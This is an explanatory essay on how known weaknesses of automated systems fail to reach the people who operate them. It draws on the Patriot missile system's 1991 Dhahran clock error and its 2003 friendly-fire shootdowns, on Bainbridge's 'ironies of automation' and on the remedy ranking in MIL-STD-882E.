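# Known automation weaknesses that never reach the operators

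## How a known weakness is meant to reach the operator

Organisations often learn from a test or an earlier incident that an automated system fails in a particular way, but the people who operate the system never hear of it. Tests indicated that the US Army's Patriot air defence missile system could mistake aircraft for missiles. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that this finding did not reach crew training or written procedures. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

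A weakness is known if someone in the responsible organisations has recorded it. The operator is whoever runs or supervises the system in use, such as a missile crew member, a pilot, a driver or a clinician. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. He found problems with MANPRINT, the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it, and many of them are not specific to missiles.

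### Supervisory control

Operators once controlled most machines directly. Under supervisory control, the machine acts, and the human watches and steps in when something goes wrong. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) compares two modes of the Patriot missile system. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if a human authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless a human stops it, so the missile launches if the operator hesitates.

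In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why monitoring automation is hard. Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the work better than a person, then ask a person to check that it is working well. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. In complex processes, the monitor also needs to know what correct behaviour would be at each moment, which takes special training or special displays. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) repeats one lesson of Bainbridge's paper, now a classic, which is that unskilled monitors would not understand what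 they were seeing or know what to look for.

Bainbridge was writing about knowledge of correct behaviour, but knowledge of the machine's errors matters at least as much, because a wrong label on a radar screen can look exactly like a right one. An operator who cannot recheck every decision can still recheck a few, and needs to know how the machine goes wrong to choose which ones. Without that knowledge, the operator can only doubt everything, which loses the benefit of the automation, or doubt nothing. Hawley therefore says that safe use requires crews to accept that the system is fallible and learn which situations need extra scrutiny.

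### Five steps from the test to the crew

If nobody repairs the machine, a weakness has to pass five steps before an operator can do anything about it:

1. Found: a test or an incident brings the weakness to light.
2. Reported: the people who found it tell others, in terms that convey how serious it is.
3. Assigned: the job of dealing with it goes to someone with the authority to act.
4. Taught: instructors and writers of procedures put it into training, doctrine or manuals.
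5. Usable: the operator can apply the knowledge in the time the situation allows.

Testers may find a weakness late or miss it altogether. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational tests, in which the intended users try out a system in realistic conditions. DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*, a review of weapons programmes for 2013, lists 44 programmes with significant problems. In 12 of them, the problem came to light only in operational testing, although DOT&E thought that earlier engineering tests should have caught it. One was a submarine sonar whose active mode could hardly detect ships in waters with strong echoes. The early tests had taken place in milder conditions, and the flaw was discovered just hours before the operational test was due to start. Weaknesses in how people and machines work together are even harder to find. Hawley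 met testers who wanted to cover the human side mostly with questionnaires, although operators new to a system often "don't know what they don't know".

Ten more of the 44 programmes went into operational tests with a problem that engineering tests had already identified, and the operational tests identified it again. The 2012 edition of DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* reports a similar pattern in readiness reviews, which assess whether a system is fit to enter its main operational test. Four of seven reviews advised against proceeding, but all four programmes proceeded. Two of 12 later reviews advised waiting, and those programmes also proceeded. A portable radio did as badly as predicted, but the reviewers were wrong about the Gray Eagle drone, which did well because its reliability targets rested on faulty modelling.

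Reports can also lose their force because of how they are labeled. When Hawley's team reviewed some 20 years of Patriot assessments, they found that the most common way to play down a human-performance problem was to call it an isolated training issue that the schools or units could fix later, which they mostly never did.

Part of the reason lies in the third step. A US Army programme manager, who is responsible for equipment and software, has to answer a test finding with a "get well" plan. The Army will not release the equipment without one, and an independent evaluator follows the plan's progress. When Hawley wrote in 2007, there was no such requirement for training. A finding about training had to go to the command that runs the Army's schools and to the commands that run its units. The evaluator could inform these commands but judged that it had no authority to give them tasks. So when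 engineers declined to fix a weakness on the ground that training would handle it, the problem passed to commands that did not have to acknowledge it or plan a remedy.

DOT&E's 2013 review includes one example of the fourth step failing and one of it working. The Navy planned to test its Mk 54 torpedo from helicopters, using settings optimised for the scenario. Aviators, testers and developers then discovered in discussions that the helicopter could not apply those settings and that the published tactical guidance was inaccurate. One community managed the torpedo and another the aircraft's fire control and tactics, and a wider Navy investigation found gaps in communication between them. The step worked for a sonar system in which patrol aircraft drop fields of buoys. Tests showed that how a real target appears to the operator can vary greatly with the waters and the type of target. The Navy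 discarded data from a test in May 2013, changed how it planned to use the system, gave the crews more training and repeated the test that October.

Operators can be told about a weakness in a form they cannot use. Hawley puts the time for a decision in one of the 2003 shootdowns at less than ten seconds. Bainbridge observed that an operator who must act quickly can act only on minimal information, because a wide view of the system's state takes time to build up. Heavy practice on a realistic simulator, with a good understanding of the possible failures, can give the operator some more time. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge argued that the response must be automatic and reliable, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

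### The order of remedies

Safety engineers rank the ways of dealing with a hazard, and telling the operator comes last. The US Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), lists five remedies from most to least effective. Engineers are to move down the list only where the better remedies are not feasible or do not do enough.

| Remedy | Illustration: a missile system that mistakes aircraft for missiles |
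|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard by design | Sensors and software that cannot confuse the two |
| Reduce the risk by changing the design | Software that demands stronger evidence before it assigns the label "missile" |
| Add engineered features or devices | A lock that prevents a launch against anything that returns a valid friendly signal |
| Add warning devices | An alert on the screen when a classification is doubtful |
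| Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | A written rule to check speed and height before firing, with practice on wrong labels |

MIL-STD-882E dates from 2012 and received its first change in September 2023. In *MIL-STD-882E*, presented at a conference in October 2024, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, and that a successor would follow only if the responsible council approved one. As of May 2026, a supplement to the U.S. Air Force safety rules still required engineers to apply 882E's order of precedence.

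Under the standard, no "amount of doctrine, training, warning, caution" or protective equipment can move a hazard into the category "eliminated". For hazards that could kill or permanently disable someone, engineers should avoid relying on the lowest-ranked measures alone, which are signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. But the ranking applies within the limits of cost, schedule and performance, so a programme can settle for those measures without breaking any rule.

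It can also leave some risk in place. Before anyone exposes people to a known hazard, an official with the proper authority must formally accept the risk. For the two highest levels of risk, a representative of the users must also agree. For a system going into service, that representative is a command or agency of equal standing to the official. The paperwork, including the users' agreement, can therefore be complete before any crew member has heard of the hazard.

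Handling any weakness the engineers have not designed out becomes the operator's task, whether or not anyone says so. Bainbridge noted that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves behind the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In her account, these tasks are an arbitrary collection, and little thought goes into supporting the person who does them. On Patriot, Hawley found that designers and testers had paid little explicit attention to what these leftover tasks were or whether operators could reasonably perform them. The Army assumed that crews would make up for the known classification errors, but no one ever tested this assumption.

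The ranking also has a drawback, because it orders remedies by how well they work and the best ones can take years. Patriot's developers kept pursuing technical cures for misclassification, such as more artificial intelligence, and in the meantime the crews went without even the weakest remedy, training. Developers who plan to fix the software later have good reason not to settle for training as the permanent answer, but their plan doesn't justify leaving it out while the fault remains.

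### Design weaknesses and current faults

A design weakness is present in every copy of a system. A current fault, such as a dead sensor or a failed radio, is something broken in one unit at the moment of use. Technicians can fix a current fault by repairing or replacing the unit, but a replacement will have the same design weakness.

The first record of a design weakness is usually a test report. A hazard log then tracks it. MIL-STD-882E requires a log that lists each hazard, the measures chosen against it, the evidence that they work and any formal acceptance of risk. Contractor and government must both have access to the log, but neither document is written mainly for the operator. The operator learns of the weakness from a revision of the manual or, if the matter is urgent, from a safety notice, a short bulletin from the manufacturer or the responsible authority.

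Information about a current fault is relevant for hours or days, so the natural time to pass it on is the shift handover, when the outgoing crew tells the incoming one what is out of order. Bainbridge mentions operators of manually controlled plants who came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. The automation can also report a fault itself, and a design standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, calls for it to inform the user when it fails or degrades. But an automatic controller can compensate for a developing failure and so hide it until it is beyond control, which is why Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

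A design weakness can exist without triggering an alarm. A missile system can misclassify an aircraft as a missile even when it has no broken parts and passes every self-check. The operator then depends on having been told about the weakness beforehand.

### Reasons for telling operators less

There are good reasons not to tell operators everything, and the most obvious is overload. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put information overload first in a list of ten challenges for supervisory control in networked warfare. A complex system may have hundreds of recorded defects, and a manual that gave each one a paragraph would make the few deadly ones hard to find. Bainbridge made the same complaint about alarms, saying that too many flashing red lights confuse more than they help. The risk of overload is a good reason to choose which weaknesses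 to include, but it hardly justifies leaving out one that could bring down a friendly aircraft.

Militaries have reason to keep a weapon's weaknesses secret, because an enemy who knows when it misjudges its targets can exploit the error. DOT&E withheld details of problems with an air-to-air missile and an air-launched decoy because they were classified, and the official inquiry reports on the Patriot shootdowns were also classified. But classification mainly keeps information from outsiders. Crews who already handle a secret weapon can receive secret instruction about it, unless the rules on who may read which report prevent this.

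The worry that warnings will reduce operators' trust is harder to dismiss. Hawley, a persistent critic of blind faith in Patriot, also warns that operators who trust the automation too little and hold it back could be overwhelmed in an attack by many ballistic missiles at once. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which performance got worse with a computer aid, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. A vague warning that the system is sometimes wrong could well cause such distrust. A warning that names the conditions in which the system fails should, in principle, leave trust unchanged in other conditions. Psychologists have been testing since 1993 how far this holds in practice.

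Finally, the people in charge may believe that an existing procedure already covers the case. Sometimes they are right, because the response is the same whatever the cause and the operator can see when to begin, so the operator doesn't need to know the cause. But procedures cannot cover every possibility, as Bainbridge pointed out, and organisations train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to fill the gaps. The belief is most likely to be wrong when the hard part is recognising the situation. If the screen labels an aircraft a missile, a crew with a drill for incoming missiles will carry it out correctly against the aircraft, unless someone has told them that the label can be wrong.

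## The Patriot missile system to 1991: automatic mode and the clock error

Patriot is a mobile air defence system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. The US Army intended it for Europe, where it expected to face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, and first put it into service in January 1984. A battery has one radar, one control station and up to eight launchers with four missiles each. The control station is a shelter on the back of a truck, and is the only part with people inside during a battle. According to the Army's manual for Patriot battalions, *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), an officer and an enlisted operator sit at two display consoles while a third soldier handles communications.

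The radar detects an object, and the system assigns it to a class such as "true friend", "unknown" or "hostile". It then ranks the targets and guides missiles towards them. In automatic mode, the computer both chooses the targets and fires at them. Under the U.S. Army manual, the choice between automatic and semi-automatic mode depended on each unit's written procedures, so those procedures were the natural place for any warning about automatic mode. Data on the system's performance went into a separate, classified manual.

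### Engagement logic from Safeguard

Hawley once asked an engineer at Patriot's main contractor where the rules for automatic mode had come from. The engineer said they were adapted from the logic in Safeguard, the first operational US defence against ballistic missiles. The United States deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s and then gave it up under an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Once a human had approved the start of an engagement, the computer ran it largely without human involvement.

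Hawley thinks this was a reasonable choice for Safeguard. In a nuclear war, a wasted or mistaken shot matters little compared with a warhead that gets through. But Patriot works in the lower atmosphere, where friendly aircraft, enemy aircraft and missiles can be present at once and a radar track is often ambiguous. The computer is much more likely to misidentify an object there, and the mistake can kill a friendly crew.

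Hawley calls Patriot's engagement logic "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The system assigned an object to a class and acted on the result, even when the evidence was weak. Operators had to recognise the doubtful cases themselves, if they had the time and expertise.

Patriot's design made this task harder. Automatic mode was close to all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence the computer's reasoning before it fired. They could stop an engagement, but they could not set a level of automation between the two modes. *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command* (Hawley, 1994), a research note for the Army, described much of Patriot's logic as fixed in the software and "not apparent to operators". Operators who cannot see how the computer arrived at a label have little basis for guessing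 when it will be wrong.

These concerns arose before Patriot entered service. From the late 1970s until 1984, Hawley worked on studies for the system's development. Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the normal operating mode, but the studies supported the view that it was unsuitable against aircraft. When the first units received Patriot, the official guidance was not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because the logic was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

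Semi-automatic mode required operators to make several keyboard entries and switch actions, but in the 1994 note Hawley doubted that these gave them a meaningful part in the decision. A person can press the right keys in response to a computer's recommendation without examining it.

### Ballistic missiles bring automatic mode into use

Patriot's original requirements included defence against short-range ballistic missiles. According to *Patriot PAC-2 Development and Deployment in the Gulf War* (Sherman, 2003), the Army's Training and Doctrine Command dropped this requirement early on because it would have added cost, delay and technical difficulty, and because the command considered such missiles too inaccurate to be much of a threat to military targets. The project office revived the idea in the mid-1980s. A software release in July 1988 gave Patriot its first limited ability to intercept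 ballistic missiles, and the next upgrade, PAC-2, added a new warhead and fuse.

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Army had only three PAC-2 missiles, all meant for testing, and had not finished operational testing. PAC-2's designers had prepared for Soviet missiles flying at about 1,600 to 1,800 metres per second. Iraq had modified its Scud missiles to fly farther, and they reached about 2,000 to 2,200 metres per second. The Army ordered an emergency early release of new software and ran the final tests at the same time.

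A missile travelling two kilometres a second leaves no time for a person to work through each step of an engagement. Hawley accepts that defence against ballistic missiles needs more automation than semi-automatic mode provides. Crews facing Scuds in 1991 therefore switched to automatic mode. The early studies had rejected that mode for use against aircraft, so the switch did not directly contradict them. But friendly aircraft were flying in the same war, and the computer had to tell them apart from missiles.

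During the 1991 war, Scuds tended to break up as they re-entered the atmosphere, so several targets appeared on the radar screen. Sherman describes engineers hurrying to stop Patriot from tracking and engaging the false ones. Hawley mentions reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, which people attributed to classification and identification errors in automatic mode. Those reports are anecdotal, and Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in that war. In its best-documented failure that year, Patriot did not fire when a crew was relying on it to do so.

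### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, a Scud hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. Saǧlam's *Deadly Round-Off Error* reports that it also injured 98. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting the nearby air base, never engaged the missile. Investigators from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, interviewed the officials who maintained the software and checked the code themselves. Their report, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), traced the failure to the way the computer handled time.

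When the radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. It then processes radar signals only from the range gate, an area around that position. If an object appears inside the gate, the computer treats it as a confirmed Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system cannot track the missile, and the battery does not fire.

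Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, starting from zero whenever the system restarted. The computer multiplied this count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds. But one tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. In binary it is 0.000110011001100..., with the pattern 1100 repeating forever. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut off the remaining digits.

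The computer scientist Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million. Each tick of the clock therefore lost about 0.0000000954 seconds. Over 100 hours the clock ticked 3,600,000 times:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.343 seconds

At about 2,000 metres per second, a Scud travels some 687 metres in that time.

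Skeel noticed that this clock error should have almost disappeared. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if both times are slow by the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. But in the changes made for the Gulf, programmers had added a more accurate way of converting the clock time to cope with fast ballistic missiles. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, and they did not insert it in all of them. As a result, the computer was subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one.

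If two pulses were one second apart after 100 hours of running, using the old conversion for both would have given an interval of 0.999999 seconds, a harmless rounding error. But the improved conversion had been only partly introduced, so the computer used the old one for the first pulse and the new one for the second, which gave 1.3433 seconds. This dangerous error of a third of a second made the computer place the gate too far along the missile's path.

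GAO published the size of the error for different running times. These are the most important rows, with the effect on tracking:

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Effect on tracking a Scud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | Very small |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | Scud is off centre but inside the gate |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | Scud is at the edge of the gate, and the system loses it |
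| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | Scud is far outside the gate |

A shift of 55 metres was 20 percent of the gate, so the whole gate was about 275 metres across. After 100 hours, the computer was misplacing the gate by two and a half times its width. The shift distances fit the Scud speeds that Sherman reports. GAO's text gives a lower speed, about 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the shift after 100 hours roughly 575 metres, still enough to put the missile well outside the gate.

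The weakness had been unlikely to show up before the Gulf War, because Patriot was supposed to move often to avoid detection and to operate for only a few hours in one place. Its usual targets were also slower, which made the shift smaller. In the Gulf, the Army kept batteries in fixed positions to guard cities, ports and airfields against missiles that might arrive at any time.

### A warning without a number

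People in the Army knew about the error two weeks before the strike. American commanders had chosen not to attach data recorders to their Patriots for fear they might cause an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of continuous operation.

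The office confirmed the problem, corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February it sent a message warning Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and leave the target off centre, and telling them that a software change to improve targeting was on its way. The office did not define "very long". The Scud struck Dhahran on 25 February. The corrected software arrived there on 26 February because arranging air and ground transport in wartime had taken ten days.

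The Israelis found and reported the weakness, the responsible office dealt with it, and a warning went out to the users. But they could not act on the warning, because a crew whose battery has been running for days has no reason to think that eight hours is a long run, or that 20 hours is too long.

Officials told GAO that they had seen no need for more detailed guidance. They believed that the Israeli experience was unusual, that other units were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time, and that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets. This made sense for the mobile war in Europe that the designers had planned for, but not for the way the Army was using Patriot in Saudi Arabia. The reasoning was also circular, because the officials trusted crews to stay below a limit that the guidance left out and the crews therefore could not know about.

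The officials had not worked out the running-time limit for themselves either, although the calculation is simple. The project office knew that Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent. The shift grew in proportion to running time and reached 20 percent after eight hours, so it would reach 50 percent after 20 hours.

A usable instruction could have been two sentences long: "Restart the system at least every eight hours. After about 20 hours without a restart, it cannot track a Scud."

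A restart set the clock back to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. Three restarts a day would have put a battery out of action for at most four and a half minutes in 24 hours, or about 0.3 percent of the time. Restarting every four hours would have doubled the downtime and halved the largest shift, to about 27 metres. Six batteries were protecting Dhahran's airfields and seaports, so they could have taken turns restarting if commanders were worried that a Scud would arrive during those seconds. The Army had already accepted much longer interruptions. It changed Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and each installation shut a battery down for at least one to two hours.

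Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud came, so its last restart must have been on or shortly before 21 February, the day the message went out. By GAO's figures, it had passed the 20-hour limit more than three days before the strike, and from then on the crew was guarding the air base with a system that could not track Scuds. The 1987 manual describes automatic checks on the state of the radar and launchers, but the clock error was a design weakness, and no part had broken. A restart even an hour before the attack would have put the gate back in the right place.

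With a correct gate, the battery could have tracked the Scud and fired at it, but the soldiers in the barracks might still have died. How often Patriot destroyed its targets in 1991 is disputed. Sherman gives estimates as high as 70 percent in Saudi Arabia and 40 percent in Israel, and notes that some people counted merely knocking a Scud off course as a success. Skeel wrote in 1992 of serious doubts about whether Patriot could hit Scuds at all. A number in the message would have given the crew a chance to fire that they did not have.

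### Hawley's 1992 paper

After the clock error, the Army ran an endurance test to check that long running times caused no other problems. It showed less interest in investigating automatic mode. In Hawley's account, Patriot's apparent success against the Scuds encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question", and its users accepted the developers' lack of urgency about classification errors.

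In 1992, Hawley was working on a project about automated command and control at Fort Bliss, Texas, the home of the Army's air defence school. Research on people and automation, and his own earlier work on Patriot, convinced him that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using automatic mode as it had in the war. He urged caution on the people who developed the system and its training, by his account without success. He wrote a paper to focus these discussions, summarising the research and applying it to air defence. The paper remained unpublished, and the project ended late that year.

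A revised version of the paper came out 13 years later as *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). It warns that operators who believe a system is always right will skip checks they ought to make. But this version cites research up to 2004 and discusses the 2003 shootdowns, so it does not show what Hawley wrote in 1992.

The 1994 research note is a better guide to Hawley's thinking at the time, as it covers work from October 1992 to September 1993. In it, he warned that operators lose track of the situation when a computer does most of the work, and that their skills decay. He thought the drawbacks of badly designed automation would be most apparent in critical events, when crews were busiest. He also complained that developers still thought of operators as manual controllers with more complicated equipment, and that most training was based on the same idea.

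Hawley's note describes a plan for a simulator on which researchers could test different ways of dividing the work between operators and computer, including levels of automation between Patriot's two modes. He admitted that there was no evidence yet that such flexibility would keep operators alert or preserve their skills. The contract ran out of money before the team finished the simulator.

Hawley's warning was easier to set aside than the Israeli data. The data included a measurement, and the office that received them could change the software. Hawley asked for caution in how crews used and trained on a system that most people thought had just proved itself. He could not say when an accident would happen, and he concedes that specialists in his field are much better at predicting what kinds of errors people will make than when or how often they will make them.

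After the 2003 shootdowns, Hawley gave the old paper to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A few days later he saw a copy on the desk of a warrant officer, one of the inquiry's lead technical specialists. Hawley recalled that the warrant officer asked whether he had really written it in 1992, then told him it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the Iraq war.

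## Patriot in Iraq, 2003: known misclassification and three deaths

The US-led coalition sent about 60 Patriot batteries, most of them American, to the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. They could, however, defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, so virtually every aircraft a Patriot crew could see was friendly.

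American Patriots carried out 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of these successful and the ninth probably successful. In the other two, Patriot destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Hawley therefore puts the rate of fratricide (attacks on one's own or allied forces) at 18 percent of engagements.

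The rate looks very different as a share of flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,000. The board estimated that Patriot radars may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. With two million chances, an error rate of one in a million could produce two shootdowns. But friendly flights outnumbered missile engagements by more than 4,000 to one, so even if Patriot very rarely mistook an aircraft for a missile, those mistakes could account for a large share of the "missiles" on the screens. Crews who knew this would have had good reason to doubt a missile symbol.

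### The Tornado, 23 March

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams had begun their descent and were at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at 02:48 local time on 23 March, killing them both. British documents give the date as 22 March because they use Greenwich time.

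*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), published by the British Ministry of Defence, gives the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Patriot's computer identified such missiles partly by their flight path and partly by the lack of a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado's descent matched that flight path, and the aircraft did not reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

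The Tornado would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited before firing. The board thought the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew may not have had time to wait. The board says they had about one minute, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds.

A press report in the AI Incident Database places the Tornado about 16 miles, or one minute's flying time, from the battery when it was hit. That implies a speed of 960 miles an hour, much faster than a Tornado would normally fly when approaching to land. The minute may be the time a real anti-radiation missile would have needed to arrive, and the ten seconds may be the part of that minute left for a decision. Neither the board nor Hawley explains the figure.

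Even a full minute is little time for people who have never practised questioning the symbol on their display. The crew had completed their training, but it focused on generic threats rather than on the weapons Iraq actually had or on recognising false alarms.

### The F-16, 24 March

A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational test office, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking the aircraft but may not have known it was a Patriot.

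It is unclear how the F-16 appeared on the battery's screens. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports that the crew had left the system on automatic while sheltering from Iraqi mortar fire, but gives no source. If this is true, nobody was at the consoles to question the computer's label, and better training in spotting wrong labels would not have helped.

Pilots were meanwhile discovering the problem for themselves. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth on allied aircrews whom Patriot radars had locked on to. Some dropped chaff to confuse the radar, manoeuvred hard and made frantic calls to airborne controllers to get the battery to break its lock.

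### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Hawley thinks they wanted to check each target again before anything fired. To attack a ballistic missile in this mode, a battery needed a ready launcher and a track that the computer had accepted as a threat. Standby kept the launcher from firing, but once a threat was on the screen, the routine order to make a launcher ready amounted to an order to fire.

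On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Central Command, the US headquarters for the war, released a summary of its investigation 20 months later. Together with Hawley's account, The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives this sequence:

1. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its battalion's command post.
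2. The command post also designated the track as a missile.
3. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front detected a missile too, and concluded that it and the troops it was defending were the target.
4. The tactical director, who was in charge at the command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
5. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

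The tactical director wanted only to prepare for a possible engagement. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The Washington Post wrote that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary itself, in which the command post ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's version.

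Central Command found that each report of a missile increased confidence in the others. But both Patriot batteries used the same type of radar and software, so the second could repeat the first's error, which made their agreement weaker evidence than it seemed.

Investigators later attributed the missile track to electromagnetic interference with the radar, and by Hawley's account there was no ballistic missile. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the battery fired two PAC-3s, a new type of Patriot missile that destroys its target by hitting it directly. A PAC-3 switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found White's aircraft instead.

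Central Command and Hawley's own 2007 report describe the event more simply as the misclassification of an F/A-18. The distinction affects what a crew would need to know, because checking speed and height can expose a mislabeled aircraft but may not expose a false track. The speed and height displayed for a false track can result from the same error.

Riggs (2004) gives a fuller account in *Blue On Blue*. He was a television reporter who had travelled with the battalion but left before the shootdown, so he relied on unnamed Army sources for this part. They told him that the screen at Echo Battery, which fired the missiles, showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery's own position. A soldier could have called up data showing whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the battery fired before anyone did.

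The same sources described two occasions when crews held their fire. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery saw the symbol for White's wingman change from "unknown" to a ballistic missile. Alpha had orders to launch, but its officers waited to examine the flight data, and the wingman returned safely. The next day, Echo Battery's radar displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once. Echo had lost contact with the command post and had authority to shoot, but its officers did not shoot because they no longer trusted the system.

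If these reports are accurate, they are the best evidence from the war that knowing about the weakness could change what a crew did. Alpha also had more time than Echo, since it was farther from the apparent point of impact. Echo's officers had learned to distrust the screen because they had killed a pilot.

### What the tests had shown

Patriot had misclassified aircraft in a series of operational tests. By Hawley's account, software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the finding never reached crew training, tactics or unit procedures. He is less certain whether anyone told the users informally, writing that either they were not told or they were told and little effective action followed. He does not establish which happened, and this matters because failing to pass on a warning and failing to act on one call for different remedies.

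Other evidence supports his account of the tests. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, the US Joint Forces Command confirmed that Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft in an evaluation in March 2000 and again in an exercise in April 2002, less than a year before the invasion.

Hawley does not say how many aircraft the system misclassified in the tests, or how often. The press mainly reported results on whether missiles hit their targets, which do not measure how often the system would pick the wrong target. The Los Angeles Times reported that in four operational tests of the PAC-3, two of seven missiles destroyed their targets, one struck a glancing blow, and four missed or failed to launch.

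A short formula shows what the Army was assuming when it relied on operators to make up for the classification errors. Suppose the computer labels friendly aircraft as missiles in a fraction *p* of cases, and the crew catches a fraction *c* of those mistakes before firing. The fraction that ends in an attack on a friendly aircraft is then

*p* × (1 − *c*)

If *c* is 0.99, the crew stops 99 of every 100 mistaken attacks, and if *c* is zero, it stops none. The operational tests gave the Army some idea of *p*, but by Hawley's account no test established *c*. To measure *c*, the Army would have had to show ordinarily trained crews friendly aircraft that looked like missiles and count how many they tried to shoot.

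Nobody did this partly because of how the Army organised its tests. It assessed soldiers' performance under "supportability", separately from the performance of the system. A test could therefore find errors in the computer's classifications without anyone having to work out how often the computer and crew together would fire at friendly aircraft.

The assumption also conflicted with the training. Operators can catch a computer's mistakes only if they are prepared to disagree with it, and the Army was teaching Patriot crews to trust the system.

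### Hawley's causal model

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". Boards of inquiry had already examined the crews' actions in detail, so he also asked how the air defence branch had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable. Hawley's team read the boards' documents, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched crews train. They attributed the incidents to a chain of causes that began long before the war.

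The chain of causes starts with what Hawley calls "undisciplined automation". Designers automated functions, and the Army used them, without enough regard for how this would affect the operators in charge. Operators had to handle whatever the computer could not, and neither designers nor testers looked closely at how reliable the computer and crew's combined decisions would be.

The system's unacknowledged classification errors, which had been found in tests, then made matters worse, as did what a classified inquiry report called a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". Each made the other more dangerous, since people who believe a system is right have little reason to look for its errors, and errors they never hear about can't change their minds.

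Faith in the system had grown since the 1991 war and became a rule of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The rule made sense in a heavy missile attack, but it gave the crew no way to tell when they were in a different situation, such as one with many friendly aircraft overhead.

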